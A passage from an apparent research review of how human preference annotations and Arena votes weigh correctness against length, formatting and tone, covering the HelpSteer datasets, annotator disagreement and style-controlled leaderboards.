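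Other guidelines exclude presentation more explicitly, mainly when researchers want to compare models. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions and had experts compare the results. They told the experts to judge content rather than presentation, and that minor differences of style should generally not decide the outcome unless they materially affected quality. Their approximate order of criteria starts with factual correctness and ends with overall usefulness, which HelpSteer3 puts first.

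The human check in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) also puts correctness first. Length, fluency, politeness and formatting count only if the answers are otherwise tied. Annotators see a reference answer, so they don't have to find the facts themselves.

### The verdicts compared

| Rule | Polished answer has the wrong direction | Polished answer has only the wrong hour |
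|---|---|---|
| Lambert: overall judgement | Rough answer | Probably polished answer |
| Lv and colleagues: overall judgement, with an order for conflicts | Rough answer | Uncertain; the order favours the rough answer |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT evaluation: default with exceptions | Rough answer | Rough answer |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024: strict order | Rough answer, much better | Rough answer, much better if read literally |
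| Wang and colleagues, 2025: order led by helpfulness | Rough answer, much better | Probably rough answer, slightly better |
| LAION: accuracy and helpfulness first | Rough answer | Probably rough answer |
| Mercor: helpfulness, then accuracy | Rough answer | Rough answer |
| Sencar and colleagues: content only | Rough answer | Rough answer or a tie |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*: correctness first | Rough answer | Rough answer |

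When the error is serious, the rough answer wins under all the rules. If the error is trivial, the verdict probably changes under Lambert's instructions and could change under those of Lv and colleagues or HelpSteer3. Under the other rules, the rough answer still wins or at worst ties.

All this assumes the annotator notices the error. If they miss it, most of these rules favour the tidier answer or leave them free to choose it. So a reference answer, or time to search for one, may matter more than the exact order of the criteria.

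### When the content is level

Presentation has the most influence when two answers are equally good in content, and the outcome then depends partly on whether annotators can declare a tie. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 don't allow ties, because Wang and colleagues wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences. Lv and colleagues also force a choice, because in their pilot studies allowing ties made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. They settle close cases by a majority of at least three experts, and discard a pair if even a fourth expert doesn't produce a majority.

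However, if the only difference between two answers is that one uses bullet points, a forced choice records a win for one of the layouts, whereas a tie would record that the difference doesn't matter. These wins can cancel out when annotators disagree about layout, but not when they share a preference for one.

Such cases may be common. Sencar and colleagues had three senior experts compare two similar versions of their model on the same 150 questions, with ties allowed. The experts declared ties in 50%, 38% and 21% of the comparisons. If they had been forced to choose, they would have needed some other basis for those labels, and presentation is an obvious candidate. The spread suggests that people differ in how small a difference they consider worth recording.

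Under HelpSteer3's rules, annotators who consider two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This could counteract a taste for long answers, but annotators will rarely use the rule if they can find any other difference. In a 2024 example about photosynthesis, both answers are correct and one is much longer, with numbered stages and bullet points. The guidelines rate the longer answer slightly better for its style, formatting and some additional facts.

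Annotators seem to find differences that the helpfulness scores don't capture. In the HelpSteer2 data, they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Presentation may not have decided all of those pairs, because a five-point scale is coarse and two answers that both score 4 may still differ in accuracy.

### Two tensions in HelpSteer3

The first criterion in the HelpSteer3 order, the overall helpfulness score, already takes both accuracy and presentation into account, so the order puts accuracy above presentation less clearly than it appears to. A confusing layout can lower an answer's helpfulness score and then count again under coherence if the answers are still tied. When an answer is in the wrong language, the guidelines explicitly take the points lost for coherence off helpfulness as well.

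Correctness is also counted twice, so double counting doesn't by itself favour presentation. But in the HelpSteer3 order, overall helpfulness comes first, and correctness outranks coherence only when the helpfulness scores are equal. Annotators decide how much each matters within the helpfulness score, and the guidelines set no weights. In the clock example, an annotator could therefore prefer the polished answer with the wrong hour without breaking any rule.

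The language model that Wang and colleagues trained to judge answers gets even less guidance. Its instructions list correctness, clarity, following instructions, relevance and level of detail as parts of helpfulness, but don't rank them. The model must prefer one answer to the other even if both get the same helpfulness score, and the instructions give no criterion for choosing.

The other tension concerns the strength of a preference:

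| Label | Gap in helpfulness score | Difference in presentation | Difference in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 or 1 | Minor differences in clarity and formatting | Both answers are similarly appropriate |
| Better | 1 or 2 | Both are correct, but one is significantly clearer or better formatted | One follows some instructions; the other follows none or is completely wrong |
| Much better | 2 or more | Major differences in readability and formatting | One is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake |

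A major difference in readability thus earns the same label as a major mistake, even though coherence ranks below correctness. The ranking determines which answer annotators prefer, but it doesn't limit how strong that preference can be when a lower criterion decides it. In the scaled loss that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a "much better" label has three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. Two correct answers that differ greatly in layout can therefore influence the reward model as much as a pair in which one answer is badly wrong.

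The rule is defensible if "major" means that the user can hardly read the worse answer. A correct program printed on one line is of little use to a beginner who has to edit it. The required two-point gap is also fairly strict, because a correct answer compared with a perfect one would have to score 3 or lower, and the guidelines describe a 3 as missing the user's overall goal in some way. But the guidelines don't define a major difference in readability, and none of the examples published with the 2024 version, which had the same rule, shows one between two correct answers. An annotator who is fond of headings could therefore apply the label much more freely.

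### Does presentation belong in helpfulness?

The best argument for including presentation is that a score without it doesn't measure helpfulness, because good presentation can help the user more than a small error hurts. For example, a clear list of steps for assembling a bookcase, with one unimportant mistake, may well help more than correct instructions in a single 900-word paragraph.

Under a strict priority order that puts correctness first, no improvement in readability, however large, can make up for even the smallest error. Few readers would choose answers that way. An overall judgement lets the weight of presentation vary with the request, so that layout can matter a lot for assembly instructions and hardly at all for a one-word answer. If annotators score presentation separately, somebody still has to weigh the scores against each other when the developer needs a single reward.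 The annotator can see the request, so they may do this better than a developer choosing one formula for every prompt.

The case for leaving presentation out is that annotators may use it to guess at qualities they haven't checked, and researchers can't tell from a single score when they have done so. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge answers, collects separate judgements instead. Annotators choose which of two answers better completes the request, which is more human-like, which is more truthful, which is less harmful and which is best overall. They can declare a tie on any of these and must give a written reason. Researchers can then at least find the pairs in which an annotator considered one answer more truthful but preferred the other overall. The drawback is that each example takes about 12 minutes.

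People also disagree more about presentation than about facts. *BenchPreS* (2026) had three annotators judge when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. The excluded cases included distinctive formatting that some annotators might find more readable and others might find inappropriate in formal communication. A helpfulness score that includes layout will therefore partly reflect who did the labelling. Developers can also change an assistant's layout fairly easily with a standing instruction, whereas telling a model to be accurate doesn't supply facts it lacks, which is a reason to use expensive human judgement on content.

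Annotators who are told to ignore presentation can still see it. Sencar and colleagues showed their experts the raw text of each answer, with symbols in place of rendered headings and bold type. This made the formatting less attractive, but the experts could still see which answer had a list. In 2024 Wang and colleagues instead asked for the annotation tool to display finished tables and lists, since annotators were supposed to judge them.

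A middle position, which seems the most reasonable for training a general assistant, is to count presentation only for what it adds to the answer's usefulness. Lv and colleagues apply this rule to headings and bullet points, and Sencar and colleagues make a similar allowance for stylistic differences that materially affect quality. The rule would exclude style bias by definition but still credit the bookcase instructions for their numbered steps. However, annotators would have to distinguish formatting that helps the user from formatting they merely like. If they can't do that reliably, their labels won't reflect the distinction, and the case for judging presentation separately becomes much stronger.

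## What the ratings in labelled datasets show

NVIDIA's annotators scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately from overall helpfulness, so researchers can check which scores rise and fall with it. In the newer data, helpfulness correlates very strongly with correctness, only moderately with coherence, and hardly at all with verbosity. When annotators explained their choices in writing, however, they mentioned clarity and layout about as often as correctness. Most of this conflict comes from how researchers counted the words in those explanations, and from the difference between scoring an answer and choosing between two.

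### Which scores follow helpfulness

For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 US contractors rated 37,000 answers, all written by a single NVIDIA model. Each answer received all five scores from one person. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), there were about 1,000 annotators, and at least three rated each answer. The answers came from a wider range of mostly stronger models, and people wrote a few of them. Both datasets use five-point scales, recorded as 0 to 4.

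A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in an exact straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Average score, HelpSteer | Average score, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
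| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

Wang and colleagues think correctness came to matter more because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. They also conclude that length and complexity influenced annotators less than before. They welcome this because a reward model trained on such scores is less likely to treat long answers as helpful. The correlation between character count and helpfulness also fell, from 0.20 to 0.08, while the average answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,500.

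HelpSteer has no scale for tone, but Wang and colleagues also analysed volunteers' ratings in the OpenAssistant dataset. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour, so funnier answers scored slightly lower on average.

### Why correlations are not weights

In the HelpSteer2 column, the correlation for correctness is almost twice the one for coherence, but this doesn't mean that annotators gave correctness almost twice as much weight. The correlations don't show how much an annotator would take off for a given fault, or which answer they would prefer if one were more accurate and the other clearer.

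Each annotator gives all five scores, so an overall impression can affect them all. Someone who likes a tidy answer may be more willing to believe its facts, and so score it higher for correctness as well as helpfulness. An annotator who misses an error will probably give high scores on both scales, which strengthens the correlation. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that annotators find answers helpful when they believe them to be correct, and some of that belief may come from presentation.

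The scales also overlap by definition, since helpfulness takes all the others into account. In the HelpSteer data, correctness alone accounts for 73% of the variation in helpfulness and coherence alone for 40%, based on their squared correlations with helpfulness. These add up to more than 100%, so the two scales must account for much of the same variation. Wang and colleagues used the other four scales together to predict helpfulness and accounted for 73.0% of the variation, only about 0.3 percentage points more than correctness alone.

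They report that each scale made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,000 answers even a tiny contribution can be significant. Annotators may also have considered coherence when rating correctness. If they found an answer confusing and therefore gave it a lower score for correctness, the penalty for confusion would show up under correctness.

Coherence also had little room to vary in HelpSteer2, where it averaged 3.64 out of 4. A rare fault can't account for much of the variation in helpfulness, even if annotators penalize it heavily. Suppose they take one point off every untidy answer's helpfulness score, and other influences on the score have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The correlation between tidiness and helpfulness is then about 0.38 if half the answers are untidy, but about 0.12 if only one in 50 is.

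The published figures suggest that length mattered less to helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. Multiplying a scale's correlation with helpfulness by the ratio of helpfulness's standard deviation to that scale's gives the average difference in helpfulness that goes with one point on the scale. For verbosity, this fell from 0.27 to 0.10. For coherence, it rose from 0.81 to 0.97, even though the correlation fell. Less coherent answers therefore lost slightly more helpfulness per point than before, though some of them were probably marked down for being wrong.

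Coherence scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Even after they clarified the guidelines and filtered the data, kappa was 0.43 for coherence, compared with 0.79 for correctness. If annotators can't agree on how coherent an answer is, their coherence scores will correlate less with other ratings. The narrow range of scores also lowers kappa, because chance agreement is already high when nearly every answer scores 3 or 4.

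Finally, the correlations are calculated across answers to different prompts, whereas a preference label compares two answers to the same prompt. A hard question can lower the correctness and helpfulness of both answers without affecting which one the annotator prefers. Helpfulness scores are still a good guide to preferences in the HelpSteer2 data, where Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in two answers' helpfulness scores and the direction and strength of the preference.

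The fall in the correlations for coherence and verbosity is hard to attribute to a change in annotators' attitudes, because the prompts and the rating procedure differed between the datasets. Many of the HelpSteer prompts asked the model to summarise, rewrite or extract information from a supplied text, while most of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from users' conversations with ChatGPT. HelpSteer2 annotators also rated the two answers to each prompt in succession, which made it easier to score them against each other.

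### The reasons annotators gave

HelpSteer3 annotators gave short reasons for their choices, and Wang and colleagues searched these for words associated with each scale. They drew the word lists from the 500 most common words in the HelpSteer2 reasons. The list for correctness includes "accurate", "missing" and "wrong", and the one for coherence includes "clear", "repetitive" and "numbered". A reason counts towards a scale if it contains at least one word from that scale's list.

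| | HelpSteer3, all | General | Science | Code | Multilingual | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness words | 49.4% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Coherence or format words | 49.5% | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% | 66.5% |
| Length words | 31.2% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% | 46.5% |
| Average length of a reason, in characters | 215 | 228 | 223 | 247 | 144 | 483 |

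Words about correctness have their clearest lead in science, as expected, because a request for a story involves few facts. Words about length are most common for code, where the guidelines drew attention to comments. But longer reasons are more likely to include a word from any list. The reasons in HelpSteer2 are more than twice as long as those in HelpSteer3, and all of HelpSteer2's percentages are higher.

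Wang and colleagues describe the method as precise but low in recall, meaning that a match is usually right but many relevant reasons contain no match. For example, the sample reason for the photosynthesis answers in their 2024 guidelines is mainly about presentation, but a search for whole words would find nothing in it. It contains "correctly", "formatting" and "facts", while the lists contain only "correct", "format", "formatted" and "fact".

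The matches aren't always precise either. "Relevant" and "vague" are on the coherence list, but both can describe content. "List" may refer to something the user asked for, and "detailed" counts as a length word but may be praise for useful information. The method also doesn't show whether a quality affected the choice. "Both are correct, but the first is clearer" counts once for correctness and once for coherence, even though only clarity separated the answers.

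For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also used a language model to check the reasons, asking it one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a reason discussed how polite the answers were. This method doesn't depend on exact words, and it separates several aspects of presentation that the keyword lists combine or leave out.

| What the reason discusses | Share of HelpSteer2 reasons |
|---|---|
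| How informative the answers are | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| How truthful the answers are | 16.0% |
| How well written the answers are | 38.0% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| How well structured the answers are | 13.5% |
| How engaging the answers are | 2.7% |
| Grammar | 1.5% |
| Friendliness | 1.4% |
| Politeness | 0.6% |

Annotators discussed structure about nine times as often as grammar, and how informative the answers were four times as often as how truthful they were. Much of what counts as correctness here may therefore be completeness, which is harder to separate from length because an annotator who rewards the answer with more facts will often choose the longer one.

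Annotators mentioned friendliness, engagement or other matters of tone in only 5.9% of their written reasons. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but they had no comparison group without the guidance, and the reasons include only influences that annotators noticed and were willing to write down. For example, an annotator who preferred an answer because of its warm opening could sincerely describe that answer as clearer.

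### Do the scores and the reasons conflict?

The correlations come from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, and the finding that annotators mention coherence as often as correctness comes from HelpSteer3. But the difference between datasets can't explain the conflict, because both results also appear in HelpSteer2. When Wang and colleagues applied the same keyword method to it, the shares were again almost equal, at 67.7% and 66.5%, yet helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and only 0.50 with coherence.

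The counting method explains more. In the language model's classification of the HelpSteer2 reasons, correctness comes up twice as often as coherence (61.4% against 30.3%). Wang and colleagues had earlier counted keywords from the same lists in HelpSteer2 reasons and found 12.9% for correctness and 3.5% for coherence. They don't explain why these figures are so much lower than the later ones. Correctness leads in all three counts of the HelpSteer2 reasons, but its lead ranges from about one percentage point in one count to almost four times coherence's share in another. The near-equal shares in HelpSteer3 are therefore weak evidence that annotators care equally about both.

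The rest of the conflict can arise because scores describe single answers, while reasons for a preference describe the difference between two. In an invented example, an annotator judges ten pairs. In two, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the annotator chooses the right one. In the other eight, both are right, so the annotator chooses the clearer one. The wrong answers get 0 for correctness and helpfulness, the less clear answers get 3 for coherence and helpfulness, and all other scores are 4.

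Helpfulness then correlates at 0.91 with correctness and only 0.14 with coherence, even though clarity decided eight of the ten choices. This annotator put correctness first every time. If many pairs were equally good in content, following the priority order in the guidelines would produce both the high correlation for correctness and the frequent mentions of clarity.

But other rules could produce the same pattern. A stricter test would use only the pairs in which one answer scores higher for correctness and the other for coherence. How often annotators preferred the more correct answer in these pairs would show which quality they put first, at least when they had noticed the errors.

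### Estimating the effect of one property at a time

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, came closer to measuring the weight of each property by estimating its effect while holding the others constant. They used about 5,200 pairs of answers from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), where the public votes without a rubric, so the results may not hold for trained annotators. The answers came from models available in 2023.

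The researchers defined 29 properties, including friendliness, good formatting, repetition and length. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of them from 0 to 3 and counted minor, moderate and severe errors. For each property, the researchers recorded only which answer had more of it, and then fitted this formula to the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the property, −1 if B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the estimated strength of a property, and σ is the logistic function that reward models use. If the answers differ in only one property, the formula gives the probability that voters choose the answer with more of it. A result of 50% means the property makes no difference.

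Averaged over all kinds of request, voters chose the answer with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time. Li and colleagues counted an error as severe if it made the answer totally wrong, so if everything else were equal, more than a third of the votes would go to the worse answer. Moderate errors had little effect (52.5%), and minor ones had practically none (49.0%). GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same pairs, chose the answer with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time.

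The properties that voters liked best depended on the request, so a single weight for presentation would not fit all prompts. For advice, voters most liked responses that were informative, long and well formatted. In casual conversation, they valued length and friendliness above avoiding severe errors, while politeness was among the three properties they valued least. For exam questions and questions that required knowledge, they valued avoiding severe errors most.

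The voters may have missed many of the errors, and it's impossible to tell from the votes whether they missed an error or saw it and didn't mind. When four of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had flagged. HelpSteer2 annotators judged correctness for themselves, so they seem more careful than the voters partly because errors were identified differently in the two datasets.

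The formula also assumes that each property works independently, so that good formatting helps a wrong answer as much as a right one. Some properties overlap heavily. GPT-4-Turbo rated "rich information" on first impression, whether or not the information was accurate, and longer answers usually give that impression. The analysis must then estimate how much of the effect comes from length and how much from information, and those estimates could easily change with different data.

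Li and colleagues ran a small test of whether the estimates could predict which answers people would choose, and found that they identified disliked properties better than liked ones. They instructed four models to write answers with either the three properties the judges liked most or the three they liked least. Two of the researchers then compared these answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 80 requests. The most-liked properties raised the models' win rates by at most 3.75 percentage points, and two models didn't improve at all. The least-liked properties lowered every model's win rate, in GPT-3.5-Turbo's case from 23.75% to 3.75%.

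### Length in older and newer preference data

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from 2022, annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) showed this by plotting the labels against the difference in length between the answers. GPT-4 had a stronger preference for length, and often chose the longer answer even when the annotator had chosen the shorter one.

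The average HH-RLHF answer has about 310 characters, or roughly 50 words. When answers are that short, a longer one may be the one that includes what the user needed. HelpSteer3 answers average about 1,700 characters, so an additional paragraph is more likely to be padding. This may partly explain why length and helpfulness were less closely related in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, but the HH-RLHF labels can't be used to confirm this because annotators didn't rate completeness separately.

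*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The chosen answers also express slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. Length and tone could still strongly affect individual choices despite these small average differences. If half the annotators strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly prefer short ones, for example, the average difference in length will be close to zero.

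### Disagreements about style

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators' preferences conflict, using individual judgements from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

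The researchers then read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes of each disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
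| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. Either length is reasonable, because some users would like a list of things to consider and others want brief advice. Disagreements about format were often about whether an answer needed headings or lists, or how it should use them.

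This could help explain the correlation of only 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Annotators may have had definite preferences about length that cancelled out in the average, so the low correlation doesn't show that length had no effect on their judgements.

The percentages are rough because Zhang and colleagues coded small samples by hand. They coded 100 pairs from each dataset, then another 50 to test their own agreement, and found it moderate. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers rather than changing one feature at a time, so an annotator who seemed to dislike a long answer could have been objecting to an error in it. Even with large margins of error, differences in taste are clearly a major source of disagreement, and careless labelling can't explain most of it.

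*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic differences from random ones. An annotator's consistent preference for short answers is a pattern that a model can learn, unlike a misclick. The survey groups the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and these can interact. For example, an unclear instruction about length leaves more room for personal taste.

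Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are. In MultiPref, two of the four judgements on each pair come from crowd workers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Among the 2,885 pairs on which both crowd workers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two groups still ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order.

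Rankings can therefore look stable while many individual labels depend on who made them. This matters for RLHF because reward models learn from the individual labels. Jha didn't measure style, so the gap between experts and crowd workers could come from knowledge, taste or both. Only some of the large datasets let researchers study such gaps. HH-RLHF has only one judgement per pair, so researchers can't use it to tell a personal taste from a shared one.

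Average scores are a poor guide when people disagree strongly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which draws on 2,296 annotators, compares people's average scores for the most disputed examples with several measures from AI models, including reward models' scores. When the examples were selected by how often pairs of annotators disagreed, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.34.

Annotators may also make up their minds before they have read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read when choosing between two answers. They often didn't finish an answer, especially the one they rejected, and they were more likely to reread the one they chose. An annotator who stops early has seen the opening and some of the layout but may have missed a crucial correction near the end. Rereading was associated with more agreement between annotators. Reading less wasn't associated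 with more disagreement in these data, so annotators could be overlooking the same things.

Researchers usually remove much of the disagreement before they publish or train on a dataset. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, Wang and colleagues found an initial weighted kappa of 0.49. They then filtered the judgements much as they did for HelpSteer3, which removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.84. It rose to 0.88 when they also left out the 22% of remaining pairs whose judgements averaged zero. When collecting the HelpSteer2 ratings, the vendor had also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others.

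This filtering removes mistakes, but it probably also removes many pairs on which annotators had opposite tastes in length or layout. Pairs on which most annotators share a taste are more likely to remain.

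## What people prefer when they have no rubric

Annotators' labels reflect both their own tastes and the instructions they received. Votes on public websites come closer to showing taste alone, because voters have no rubric and no duty to check facts. The largest collection comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which reports more than 82 million votes by 2026. Voters tend to favour longer answers, formatting and a cheerful tone. Paid annotators like formatting too, so the two groups differ more clearly on informality, jokes and refusals.

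An Arena visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, after which the site reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if the voter didn't know which models they were comparing. Voters have one advantage over annotators, which is that they wrote the prompt themselves and know what they wanted. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one.

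### Controlling for style

Arena ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, except that it estimates one strength for each model instead of one reward for each answer. In 2024 the rankings puzzled many users. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked very high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that style was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published that August, adds four terms to the formula:

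P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms are the differences between the answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences. For a feature x, such as the number of tokens, LMSYS calculated

z = normalised (x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The normalisation then puts all four features on a common scale, so their coefficients can be compared.

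LMSYS estimated the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. The same two models meet on many prompts, and the gap in length between their answers varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the length coefficient is positive and accounts for those extra wins, so they don't raise the model's estimated strength. That strength is then an estimate of how well the model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

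| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect on votes. Assuming each feature was normalised by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins just under 51%.

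When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large. Long answers usually contain more lists, so the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. Something LMSYS didn't measure, such as the amount of useful information, could inflate the length coefficient in the same way.

The table below gives some models' ranks before and after style control. Arena lets models share a rank if their scores are too close to separate. "Hard prompts" is a category of more demanding requests.

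| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell a long way in the ranking, the Claude models rose, and the top model kept its place. The shifts were about as large on hard prompts, so style mattered beyond casual chat.

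Ranks can exaggerate the effect of style, though, because a small correction can move a model past several others with similar scores. The change in rank also depends on the choice of controls. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both.

### Tone and emojis

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, extends style control to emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic, for example) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). LMArena prompted it to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself, regardless of how happy the subject was.

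| Feature | Coefficient without length and formatting | Coefficient with length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0419 | 0.0285 |
| Positive | 0.0262 | 0.0146 |
| Neutral | −0.0463 | −0.0258 |
| Negative | −0.0516 | −0.0428 |
| Very negative | 0.0008 | −0.0034 |
| Emojis | −0.0048 | −0.0039 |

Emojis made almost no difference once the formula included tone. A very positive tone helped, but its coefficient fell by about a third when LMArena added length and formatting to the formula. It was then about an eighth of the coefficient for length, which was 0.2381.

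The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for anything, so they also include the effects of length, formatting and the quality of the models that write cheerfully. For example, LMArena's sample of a negative tone scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle about Sally's sisters, then gets the riddle wrong by answering seven instead of one. Anyone who voted against that answer may have done so because it was wrong, not because of its tone.

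Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. If so, some of what the analysis counts as tone is following the request.

Controlling for tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, whose tone was plainer.

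### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena still uses style control by default for at least some of its rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site went back to ranking models that search the web without style control. It had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study this first. The exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena also publishes the style-controlled scores for text as a dataset. A maintainer updated it by hand after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it lacked a recent model.

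Arena has since added terms to the formula for biases unrelated to an answer's layout. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. It doesn't explain the second, but users may prefer an answer that continues in a familiar style.

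Some of the newer rankings rely less on votes. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. A user who downloads a file may still have been swayed by its layout, but they have at least found a use for it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival public leaderboard that also uses style control.

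### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025 LMArena publicly criticised Meta for not making it clearer that Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental was "a customized model to ..." (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also wrote that Meta's interpretation of the existing policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to test the version of Llama 4 Maverick available on Hugging Face, and tightened its rules.

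The complaint was about Meta's disclosure, not vote tampering. Training a model to please people is also normal in RLHF. But someone choosing a model from the leaderboard would expect the score to be for the model they could download, and a version customised for voters can score higher than the ordinary one.

The experimental model's rank fell under sentiment control, which suggests that style had helped it. It is harder to tell how much style helped, because the customised version may also have differed in content.

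*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published in the same month, describes a broader problem. It reports that developers tested models privately on the site and that only some of the scores became public. This can raise a score even if nobody learns anything about style. If a company tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, random variation in the votes will make its model look better than it is. The paper also found that companies with closed models received more Arena data than open-source developers, which made it easier for them to fit their models to the site's voters.

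Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, deal with part of this. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, the model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. But developers can still test several versions in private, and Arena shares conversation data with them, so they can use the site to learn what voters like as long as they release the model that earned the score.

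### Finding the features automatically

LMSYS had to decide in advance which features to count. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that finds features in the data, and applied it to seven datasets, including Arena votes, Reddit comments and labels from paid annotators.

The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a simple neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a small set of recurring features, using only a few for each pair. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active in each pair.

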